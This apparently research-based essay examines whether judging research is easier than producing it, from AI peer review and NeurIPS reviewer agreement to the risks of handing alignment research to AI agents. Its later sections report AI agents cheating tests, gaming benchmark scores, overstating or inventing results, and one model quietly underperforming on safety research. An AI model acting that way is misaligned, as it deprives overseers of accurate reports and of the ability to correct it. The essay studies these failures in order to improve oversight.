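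Pooling helped a great deal in finding errors, because only one reviewer has to detect each error. It does little for scores, because the score from the one model that detected an error is averaged with those from the seven that didn't. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that the paper needed, so adding models may not uncover this kind of flaw.

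Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have had a perfect result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests for false alarms by including 15 clean copies among every 60 papers. When an AI reviewer complains about the numbers in a clean copy, a program checks the complaint by redoing the arithmetic. Three models decide whether a review has found a planted error, and they were unanimous 93.5% of the time. Their unanimity alone is weak evidence that they were right, but comparing a review with a known error is much easier than finding the error.

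There is also good evidence that people find AI reviews useful. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews by well-paid experts and concluded that the AI reviews were better on every measure, though the political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks the paper overclaims. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in all 134 pairs, and that three former journal editors, who looked at ten of the pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. The editors' preference is more convincing than GPT-5.5's, because one model's approval of another's work may only reflect shared tastes. But the editors judged which review was better, not whether its criticisms were true or whether it would lead to the right decision. Turner (2026), in *AI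 Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, similarly argues that AI can help to improve a paper but that an accountable editor should still decide whether to publish it.

AI reviewers can already look for errors, missing comparisons and unclear passages, as long as someone checks what they find. Letting them score papers without a person involved seems much harder to justify for now, partly because Clanuwat found that authors can still manipulate them.

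AI could help resolve a split decision when one committee notices a flaw that the other misses, but few of the split papers at NeurIPS in 2021 had a fatal flaw. A model would still give a verdict on the rest, and might give the same one every time. To find out whether it deserved more trust than either committee, we would need to test it against something other than reviewers' opinions, as researchers have done with models that forecast benchmark results.

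## Is judging research easier than producing it?

The case for letting AI systems do most AI safety research while people judge the results goes like this:

1. Experts can recognise good research when they see it.
2. Recognising good research is easier than producing it.
3. People can therefore direct AI systems that are better researchers than they are.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, is easier to evaluate than to produce. He thinks the research would go much faster if AI systems produced most of it and people concentrated on evaluating it, even if the systems were slightly worse at producing it than people are.

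Leike argues that evaluation is easier than production in most areas of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and companies can assess employees with far less effort than it takes to do the employees' work. He also gives exceptions, such as signatures, where writing your own is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours.

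He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, even a human researcher who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reason to think that experts can recognise good research eventually, but they often do so only after years of using and testing it, rather than when they first read the paper.

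Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback, also thinks checking work is easier than producing it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he argues that this disagreement explains most of their other differences, including how well they expect large organisations to work. If checking is easy, delegation works in general. A person could even split a problem among several AI systems, which would split their parts again until each piece was small enough to solve directly.

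### Flaws that buyers miss

Wentworth thinks delegation usually goes badly. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would find a flaw he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. He wouldn't have known to look for it, so the manufacturer would have had no reason to fix it. He expects AI systems to produce alignment research with the same kind of hidden flaws.

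Leike gives a similar example of food supplements, which often don't contain what the label promises, though buyers would need a laboratory to find out. So both accept that poor products spread when quality is hard to check. They disagree about how common this is, and whether research is more like phones or supplements.

One reply is that Wentworth attacks the claim that checking is easy, when delegation only needs checking to be easier than producing. His fridge may have hidden faults, but he is still much better off buying a fridge than building one. A reader makes this point in the discussion below Wentworth's essay, and adds that a purchase can be worthwhile even if a long investigation would have turned up improvements. Defenders of delegation also point out that a judge can send back difficult cases. For example, someone who asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall and gets one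 of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler.

This reply works for fridges, but its weaker claim supports only a weaker conclusion about research. If checking research is merely easier than producing it, delegation will get us more research for our time. The research we accept could still have serious flaws, and someone deciding whether to rely on a safety method needs to know whether it does.

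Wentworth also has an explanation for why the claim seems so obvious. Computer scientists often think about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that this is little evidence about other problems, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

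Many research papers don't contain enough information for a reader to judge whether their claims are true. The discussion of Wentworth's 2024 essay gives the example of a paper claiming that a certain protein plays a part in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or suspicious statistics, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the claim is true.

### Less time, less skill or fewer errors

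"Easier" could mean that judging research takes less time than producing it, that it takes less skill, or that judges make fewer mistakes. The answer can be different for each meaning.

Judging a finished paper clearly takes less time than producing it. Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. But a quick verdict can be unreliable, so we should compare the time it takes to reach a verdict of a given quality. At three hours each, the ten or so reviewers needed for a combined reliability of 0.8 would take about 30 hours, and the 22 needed for 0.9 would take 66. Both are still small fractions of 1,000 hours, although extra reviewers would not remove the errors they share.

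Judging a research idea can be no easier than producing one, because finding out whether it works, rather than whether it sounds good, usually takes much longer than coming up with it. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, an AI system produced 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Researchers later spent an average of 103 hours carrying out a single proposal.

Whether judging takes less skill than doing depends on what the judge can see. A football spectator needs almost no skill to tell who is ahead, because the scoreboard shows it. A weak chess player can count the pieces but may not understand a strong player's quiet move until much later. Research rarely has anything like a scoreboard, so a judge needs to know what a flaw would look like.

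Leike claims only that people with AI assistance have an advantage over AI systems that are *similarly* smart. If judging is easier than producing, people can judge work somewhat beyond what they could produce themselves, so they can direct a somewhat better researcher, but perhaps not a far better one. It isn't clear how large this advantage is in research.

Judges can also work faster than producers and still make as many mistakes, or more. Reviewers at ICML in 2023 spent much less time on papers than the authors did. Authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations about as well as review scores did for accepted papers, and better for rejected ones.

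### What the NeurIPS agreement figures show

Leike's main evidence about research is the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions and, he writes, agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers chosen for talks or spotlights. He finds this impressive given how little time reviewers spend. He notes that people who labelled AI outputs for OpenAI agreed with one another only about 70–80% of the time.

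These figures are less impressive once we allow for chance. Committees that accepted papers at random would have agreed on 65% of them. The 94% seems to be the share of all papers on which the committees would have agreed if NeurIPS had accepted only talks and spotlights. Random committees would also have agreed on 94% in that case.

Correcting for chance also reverses the comparison with OpenAI's labellers. Two labellers choosing between two outputs at random would agree half the time, so their 70% to 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.35 for the NeurIPS committees.

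Leike's argument still has some force. Agreement at chance level would have counted against his plan, but the committees agreed more often than that, and reviewing a paper took about 1% of the effort of writing one. The experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement beyond chance came from insight and how much from shared error.

### Do authors know how good their own papers are?

Authors know far more about a paper than its reviewers do. If that knowledge were enough to recognise good research, co-authors would mostly agree about which of their joint papers is better. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) tested this by surveying NeurIPS 2021 authors shortly after the submission deadline and asking those with several submissions to rank their papers by scientific contribution.

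When two co-authors both ranked the same pair of joint papers without a tie, they disagreed about the order 32% of the time. Authors disagreed with NeurIPS about as often. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher in 34% of cases.

Under the arcsine formula, the co-authors' agreement rate of 68% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, and two NeurIPS committees would have ranked a random pair of papers the same way about 70% of the time that year. People who had worked on both papers for months therefore agreed about as often as groups of strangers who had spent a few hours on each. The comparison is rough because authors could declare a tie when unsure and may have favoured the papers they contributed to most.

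This supports the claim that judging research takes less time than producing it, since a few reviewers seem to agree with each other about as much as a paper's co-authors do. But it casts doubt on the idea that experts recognise good research when they see it. If co-authors still disagree on about a third of rankings, more careful reading probably won't settle their disagreements. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard, or even impossible. They point out that many statistical models of peer review assume each paper has a true quality, such as the *q* in *s* = *q* + *c* + *e*.

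Authors were also poor at predicting whether NeurIPS would accept their papers. Their median estimate was a 70% chance, although the survey had told them that the conference usually accepted about 21% of submissions. It accepted 25.8% that year. Estimates up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that, a higher estimate did not mean a better chance. About half of the estimates were 75% or higher. Even a paper that one committee has accepted has only about a 50% chance of being accepted by a second, so few authors could have had good reason to be that confident.

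Reviewing experience did not fix the problem. Rastogi and colleagues scored the estimates by their squared error, so perfect predictions would score 0 and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review averaged 0.36, and those invited to be area chairs or senior area chairs averaged 0.33, so both groups would have done better by answering 50% for every paper.

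These results may measure optimism more than judgment, since people can be biased about their own work and still assess other people's fairly. The survey also got estimates for only 27% of possible author-paper pairs, and some authors may have exaggerated in case a reviewer saw their answer.

In about half of the responses to a follow-up survey after the first reviews, authors said their opinion of their paper's contribution had changed. Many had apparently learned something from reviewers that they had not learned in months of work, or were at least persuaded by them. Even for papers that NeurIPS later rejected, authors reported a higher opinion than before in more than 30% of responses.

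### Two AI proposals in a real competition

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Anthropic Fellows Program. The other proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The people making the selection did not know that any proposals were AI-written, and none of them noticed.

The model had written 40 proposals. One of the three researchers read them all and picked three, and the other two chose the final pair. They then put the proposals into the usual format and made small style changes. One proposal, about whether an AI agent could hide bad behaviour from a second model that summarises the agent's reasoning, came 37th out of 74. The other, about ways to structure a model's reasoning so that what it writes reflects how it really reaches an answer, came last.

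Baig and colleagues take this and other feedback as evidence that AI models can write proposals that experts consider comparable to human ones, at least after some human selection. They attribute this partly to the models' ability and partly to the limits of reviews that take half an hour or less. The second explanation is easy to believe, because if the selection was as reliable as a single NeurIPS reviewer, a proposal worse than 84% of its competitors would still finish in the top half about a quarter of the time.

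The trial also tested the researchers' judgment, since they had considered these two proposals the best of 40. The low rankings are not strong evidence that their judgment was poor, because two proposals picked at random from the 74 would both finish 37th or lower about a quarter of the time.

The last-placed proposal, which began by sorting possible methods into categories, suggests how judging might get easier with practice. Baig and colleagues' instructions for TASTE's proposal generator describe inventing categories as the most common and most damaging habit in AI-written proposals. Once an expert has identified a habit like this, a less skilled judge can look for it, which partly answers Wentworth's worry that buyers don't know what to look for. But Baig and colleagues also told the model to avoid the habit, and a model can do that without having better ideas.

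### Ideas that AI models did not produce

A judge can only choose from what someone has produced. For IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers later published in 2026. Because even researchers in the same field overlap only partly, the team also measured how much the 2026 papers overlapped with one another. The AI proposals' overlap with the papers was about 26% of that human level for cited literature and 18% for ideas.

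The gap was largest for concrete methods. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the approach of fewer than 1% of the human papers in every field, while 4% to 7% of the human papers shared an approach with another human paper. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not come close to closing the overall gap. Even a perfect judge could not have found most of the researchers' approaches among these proposals, because no model had suggested them. We would expect this if producing research is harder than judging it.

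However, an idea can match a later paper without being good. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* and warn that a vague forecast can match many papers. When models forecast from a summary of recent work, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 95% of cases, against 76% for GPT-4.1. The Qwen2.5 models' forecasts were also broader. In IdeaTaste, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but human reviewers gave it the lowest ratings.

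Those reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half human papers, without being told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower than the human papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. If the reviewers were right, they could recognize a weak idea even when it was well written, as a judge of AI research must. But nobody carried out the proposals to see whether they would succeed. The human documents also had an advantage because they described work that had already led to a paper. In 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, the reviewers guessed that AI had written them, which may have influenced the scores.

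### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics is a useful contrast because a computer can check some proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*).

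For those 325 or so papers, checking the proof takes almost no skill, since anyone can run the program. For the other 400, a mathematician has to read the argument and might easily overlook a wrong sign.

A proof checker does not show whether a theorem is worth knowing. OpenAI's model largely didn't have to judge this because it didn't choose its own problems. It was given about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt for each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The proof checker would not help a mathematician decide which of the 722 manuscripts to read first.

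One reader of Wentworth's essay wondered whether AI systems could supply proofs along with their alignment research. Another comment shows why this might not be enough. If an AI gave you a proof that a particular fridge is the best one for you, you would still have to decide whether its assumptions correctly describe what you want, and you may not know yourself well enough to do that.

### Which parts of a judgment are easier than producing the work?

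Finding a fatal flaw can take much less work than writing the paper, because a reader needs to find only one broken step and doesn't have to know how to repair it. Being confident that a paper has no such flaw is much harder, since reviewers often miss errors.

Judging research is harder still if the author is trying to hide something. Leike gives the example of AI training code with a backdoor, a hidden way to make the trained model misbehave. Someone can plant one by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this would miss it. He accepts that rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

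Checking whether an idea is new looks harder than producing the idea. No search of earlier work can prove that it is new, and an AI model can generate ideas much faster than an expert can search the literature for each one.

Predicting a result takes far less time than running the experiment, but the experts who tried to predict benchmark winners did no better than chance. Repeating a finished experiment is a more trustworthy check, and it should still take less time than the original research because nobody has to repeat the failed attempts.

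Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, suggests using repetition in this way. He reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and says research taste could become a bottleneck. To get around this, he suggests letting AI models try many things, including some that a researcher with better taste would skip, then filtering the findings and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication could show that a finding is real, but someone would still have to decide which findings were interesting.

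There is the least reason to expect judging research to be easier than producing it when the judgment is about importance. A researcher who chooses a problem has already judged it worth solving, so the producer and the judge need the same ability. People also agree poorly about importance, as the impact ratings at NeurIPS in 2014 showed.

AI models' judgments of importance also differ from those of experts. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which of two proposals would matter more for AI safety. The answers correlated strongly with the models' own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the experts' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). The models' answers about which proposal was more novel correlated better with the experts' preferences (0.36 to 0.51).

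## What does this imply for handing research to systems more capable than their reviewers?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Some of OpenAI's researchers told the company that the agents still lack research taste, though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

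As systems like these take over more of the work, people will spend more of their time judging it. A developer can use reviewers' verdicts to pick the best of a system's outputs, to train the system, or to decide whether to believe its conclusions. Errors that reviewers share can ruin the picking and training, while random errors mostly slow them down.

### Picking the best output

Suppose an AI system writes many studies of the same safety question, one reviewer with a reliability of 0.29 scores them all, and the developer keeps the study with the highest score. Suppose also that the quality of the studies follows a normal distribution. If random noise is the only flaw in the scores, a larger pool leads to a better pick on average.

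Now suppose that one study in 100 has a flaw that makes its result look like a breakthrough, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. Every reviewer misses the flaw and gives the study a top score, although it is only average. The developer will pick a flawed study whenever the pool contains one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ for a pool of *n* studies.

| Studies in the pool | Quality of the pick, noise only | Chance of picking a flawed study | Quality of the pick, with the flaw |
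|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10% | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 63% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.74 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

(Quality is in standard deviations above the average study.)

With the flaw, the best pool size is about 20 to 25 studies, and a larger pool makes the pick worse. Extra reviewers don't change the third column, because they all miss the flaw. Ten reviewers choosing from 100 studies would make a worse pick (0.82) than the same ten choosing from 10 studies (1.24).

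The example is extreme, since a real flaw may raise a study's score only a little. Such a flaw would do less damage but would still be more common among the winners of large pools than of small ones. A capable system can also make the pool larger than it looks by drafting many versions and submitting only the one it expects reviewers to like.

### Training on reviewers' verdicts

Training does more than selection because it changes what the system produces next. Suppose the developer keeps the 100 highest-scoring studies out of 1,000 and trains the system to write more like them. The next 1,000 studies are as good on average as the ones the developer kept, and vary as much as before. With a perfect judge, average quality would rise by 1.75 standard deviations per round. With one noisy reviewer it would rise by 0.95, so the developer would need nearly two rounds to get the same improvement.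 That costs time and computing power, but the system still gets better. (This again assumes that very large errors are rare.)

The flaw spreads much faster. The first 1,000 studies include 10 flawed ones, and all 10 make the top 100. About 10% of the next 1,000 studies therefore have the flaw, enough to fill the next top 100. After a second round of training, every study has it. The scores rise throughout, so the training appears to the developer to be working.

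Real training doesn't copy its examples this faithfully, but something similar may already be happening. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that aim to do well in training instead of doing the task well. It says the main cause is how developers grade work that is hard to check, and that the behaviour reflects habits and motivated reasoning rather than deliberate sabotage.

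### How a safety assessment could be wrong without any deceit

A developer can't use a ranking alone to decide whether to trust a system's conclusions, because the best of 1,000 studies can still be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine what this means for alignment research. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

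Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish whether the next one is safe. People and agents carry out studies and combine them into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the new agents. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the assessment could still be convincing and badly wrong.

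They argue that developers can't measure alignment directly, because nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and someone has to judge what the results mean for the real system. That task is fuzzy, and human judgment on it may be systematically flawed. If developers train agents on such judgments, the agents will make mistakes, and those that survive will be the kind reviewers don't notice.

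People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an AI system's errors could be harder to spot:

- Training for human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
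- Agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes.

Even if each study is sound on its own, the developer can go wrong in combining their results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, all ten would mislead about 6 times in a million. But if the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error in it would make all ten papers misleading, the chance that they all mislead is at least 10%. Relying on a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the developer then has to trust whoever chose them.

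Science usually recovers from shared errors because later experiments expose them. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

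This argument is about what could happen, and no experiment has tested all of its steps together. Its proponents cite errors from today's models that people caught. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks designed to be impossible. They accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to see. The claim about correlated mistakes has the most independent support, since panels of AI reviewers have turned out to be worth only a few separate judges.

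### Which research is easiest to hand over?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that some types of research are easier to judge than others, and that much alignment research belongs to the easier types.

| Type of research | How people judge it | Examples in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable ("number go up") | A clear score | Reducing how often a model flatters users or cheats on tasks |
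| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes formal proof | Studying a model's internal workings |
| Conceptual | Thinking and arguing | Identifying new threats, or making an overall case that a system is safe |

Measurable research is easiest to automate because the score can serve directly as a training signal. Normal science is harder because someone must decide whether an experiment was worth running and what its results mean. But Carlsmith points out that people have a good record of judging such work in physics and biology. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem, because they will want AI systems to do research in many other sciences.

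He is more worried about conceptual research, where people argue and reach a view but never find out whether it is right. He hopes automated experimental research can help first, for example by testing which methods of AI-assisted review work and by improving the tools for looking inside models. Developers could then use those methods and tools to judge conceptual work.

Carlsmith also argues that AI researchers only need to match the best human experts, and could then help to align more powerful systems. If people could ever have solved alignment on their own, they must be able to recognise good alignment research by other people. But he sees a gap in this argument, because we usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and we may not have the same evidence about an AI system.

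The NeurIPS experiments are a reason to temper Carlsmith's optimism about normal science. Most of the papers were ordinary machine learning research, with experiments or proofs, and the committees still disagreed about a quarter of them. The good record he describes is one that whole fields earned over decades, as other scientists repeated the experiments and built on the results. A developer who has to judge thousands of new studies within weeks would rely on something closer to a conference review. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case, the argument that a particular system is safe to use, is partly conceptual. The final decision is therefore among the hardest to check, even if most of the studies behind it are easier.

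### Can developers work around fuzzy tasks?

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike guesses that his team made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks because the ones they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning. He still thinks developers can automate alignment research, mostly by making more of it measurable. Automated tests can already estimate how often a model misbehaves or how well a safeguard resists attack. In other areas, he suggests writing a scoring guide, training models against it and revising it until it becomes hard to cheat.

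He also suggests training models on examples of good research taste. That may be difficult, because researchers would have to agree on the examples, and those in TASTE agreed barely more often than chance before discussion. Leike notes that decisions about taste take up very little of his team's time, but a five-minute decision can determine whether the next three months of work are useful.

A reader argued in a comment below the essay that fuzzy judgments can't be separated from the rest of the work. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and nobody can check every choice. Leike replied that most of these choices don't matter much and he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. That would catch many errors, though a reviewer who sees only the final results may not know which choices produced them.

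Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) proposes training AI systems on work that people can grade. This helps with the hardest research only if good performance carries over to work that people can't grade. Bowkis and colleagues consider this idea one of the two most promising, but they see a circular problem. To find out whether the skill carried over, someone has to evaluate the work that people can't grade, and if people could do that reliably, they could have trained the systems on it.

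The other approach they consider promising is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. A judge might follow a debate between two models, or split a hard question into parts that are easier to answer. But some parts will still be fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods don't deal properly with parts whose errors are correlated. One way to test such methods is to have non-experts use them on questions that experts can answer, and see how close their answers come to the experts'.

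### Automated researchers with a measurable goal

Automated research already works well where a score exists. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a problem that resembles people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

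The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. When the researchers later tried one of the agents' best ideas from the main task with Anthropic's full-scale training system, it brought an improvement of only half a point, which could be due to chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the main difficulty is shifting from having ideas to designing tests that agents can't cheat.

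*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a similar study with stronger safeguards. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once and describe its method before seeing any results, while a separate model checked the code. For all ten behaviours, the winning method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

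The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. This comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. Chen and colleagues add that the winning score is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The agents did equally well with and without a human idea to start from, which is fairer evidence of their ability. Once someone has chosen a problem and good benchmarks for it, human research taste may add little.

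Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, since methods can be tested on a benchmark rather than judged by a person. Their success therefore supports Carlsmith's optimism about measurable research but doesn't resolve the worry about fuzzy tasks.

### What happened when experts judged delegated research?

Trials of more open-ended research have gone much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the model and access to graphics processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results like conference submissions. On the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

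The agents did all the engineering without help, and the authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable. But the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent was looking for a way to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles what the model was built for. When a few signals from inside the model failed, the agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called a huge leap.

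Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to misrepresent results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The papers fell short partly because of how the agents handled feedback. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. The agents responded by adding qualifications, and gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI tool. It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

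The trial has limits. It covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the problems were not specific to one model.

The experts recognised poor work, which is somewhat reassuring. But they had spent months on the same questions, and the work was bad enough that they had little doubt. If research were handed to more capable systems, reviewers would have to judge plausible answers to questions that no person has already worked through.

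Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and the models' write-ups overstated their results. In this case a measured score showed how far short the models had fallen, which would have been harder to judge from the write-ups alone.

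False claims were even more common in *Into the Unknown*, for which scientists at US national laboratories supplied 15 unpublished research directions. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every direction, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. The records made the errors easy to establish, but reviewers who see only a paper don't have them.

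None of these trials shows that the agents meant to deceive anyone. But developers can't assume that a system always does its best, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

### Carrying out a random sample

Developers usually test the ideas that reviewers like, so they rarely learn which rejected ideas were good. Carrying out a random sample of all the ideas, including the rejected ones, would show whether reviewers' scores predict how well ideas work. This takes a lot of work, about 103 hours per proposal in the study by Si and colleagues.

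Sampling from all the ideas is also a slow way to find a rare flaw. In the example with 1,000 studies, 10 of which are flawed, a developer would have to repeat about 260 randomly chosen studies to have a 95% chance of including a flawed one, which would take nearly 27,000 hours at that rate. But all 10 flawed studies are among the 100 with the highest scores, so repeating 25 of those at random would give the same chance in about 2,600 hours. A developer therefore needs two samples, one from everything the system produced and one from the work that reviewers chose.

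AI agents could do some of this more cheaply, as they did for Kanke's 415 small experiments, though they might repeat the errors of the system they are checking. Even a successful replication wouldn't show that the research question mattered.

### Keeping track records

Reviewers could write down specific predictions, such as which of two methods will work, and compare them with the results later. This takes only a few minutes, but a useful record takes a long time to build. It takes about 200 predictions to reliably distinguish a reviewer who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing.

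AI systems can also be judged by their predictions, and they can make 200 in an afternoon if the experiments are quick. A good record could justify trusting a system on similar questions even when people can't follow its reasoning. But the record only covers questions that have been answered. A system that is excellent at predicting the results of day-long experiments may still be poor at judging which research will matter in ten years. One model's record also may not apply to its successor.

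### Asking narrower questions

A developer can ask whether a paper meets specific conditions instead of whether it is good. For *Into the Unknown*, scientists each wrote down what a paper on their own research direction would have to contain. That made the papers easier to grade, although there was no correct answer to compare them with. But a specialist who knew the problem well had to write the conditions in advance, and that will be harder when a system works on questions that no person understands.

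The conditions were necessary but not sufficient, so a paper could meet them all and still be of little value. None of the 135 papers met them all. If developers trained agents on the conditions, the agents would probably learn to satisfy them in ways the scientists hadn't intended, much as the agents in the weak-to-strong study exploited patterns in their data. Chen and colleagues found that using several different tests at once makes this harder. Someone still has to weigh the narrow answers against one another to reach a decision.

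### Using independent judges

A second group of judges helps most if it doesn't miss the same flaws as the first. In the earlier example, suppose an outside judge catches half of the flawed studies and the developer throws those out. The chance of picking a flawed study from a pool of 100 falls from 63% to 39%. From a pool of 1,000, it falls only from over 99.9% to about 99%. Getting it below 10% for the larger pool would take seven such judges, each independently catching a random half of the flawed studies and raising no false alarms.

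Judges who know enough to spot flaws but don't all make the same mistakes are hard to find. People from other fields are less likely to share a specialist's assumptions, but they may not know enough to spot the flaw. AI models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. To measure the problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use a model to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to catch them with AI help. The result would overstate how well reviewers catch errors if real errors are stranger than the planted ones.

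It also matters when the developer consults an independent judge. If the judge's scores help to train the system, the system can learn to satisfy that judge too. Chen and colleagues avoided this by keeping one set of behavioural tests out of training and the choice of the winning method, and using it only at the end. A developer could likewise reserve a few human experts and show them only finished work. Their verdicts would be noisy and few, but the system would have had no chance to learn their particular mistakes. The developer would lose that advantage by revising the system until those experts approved.
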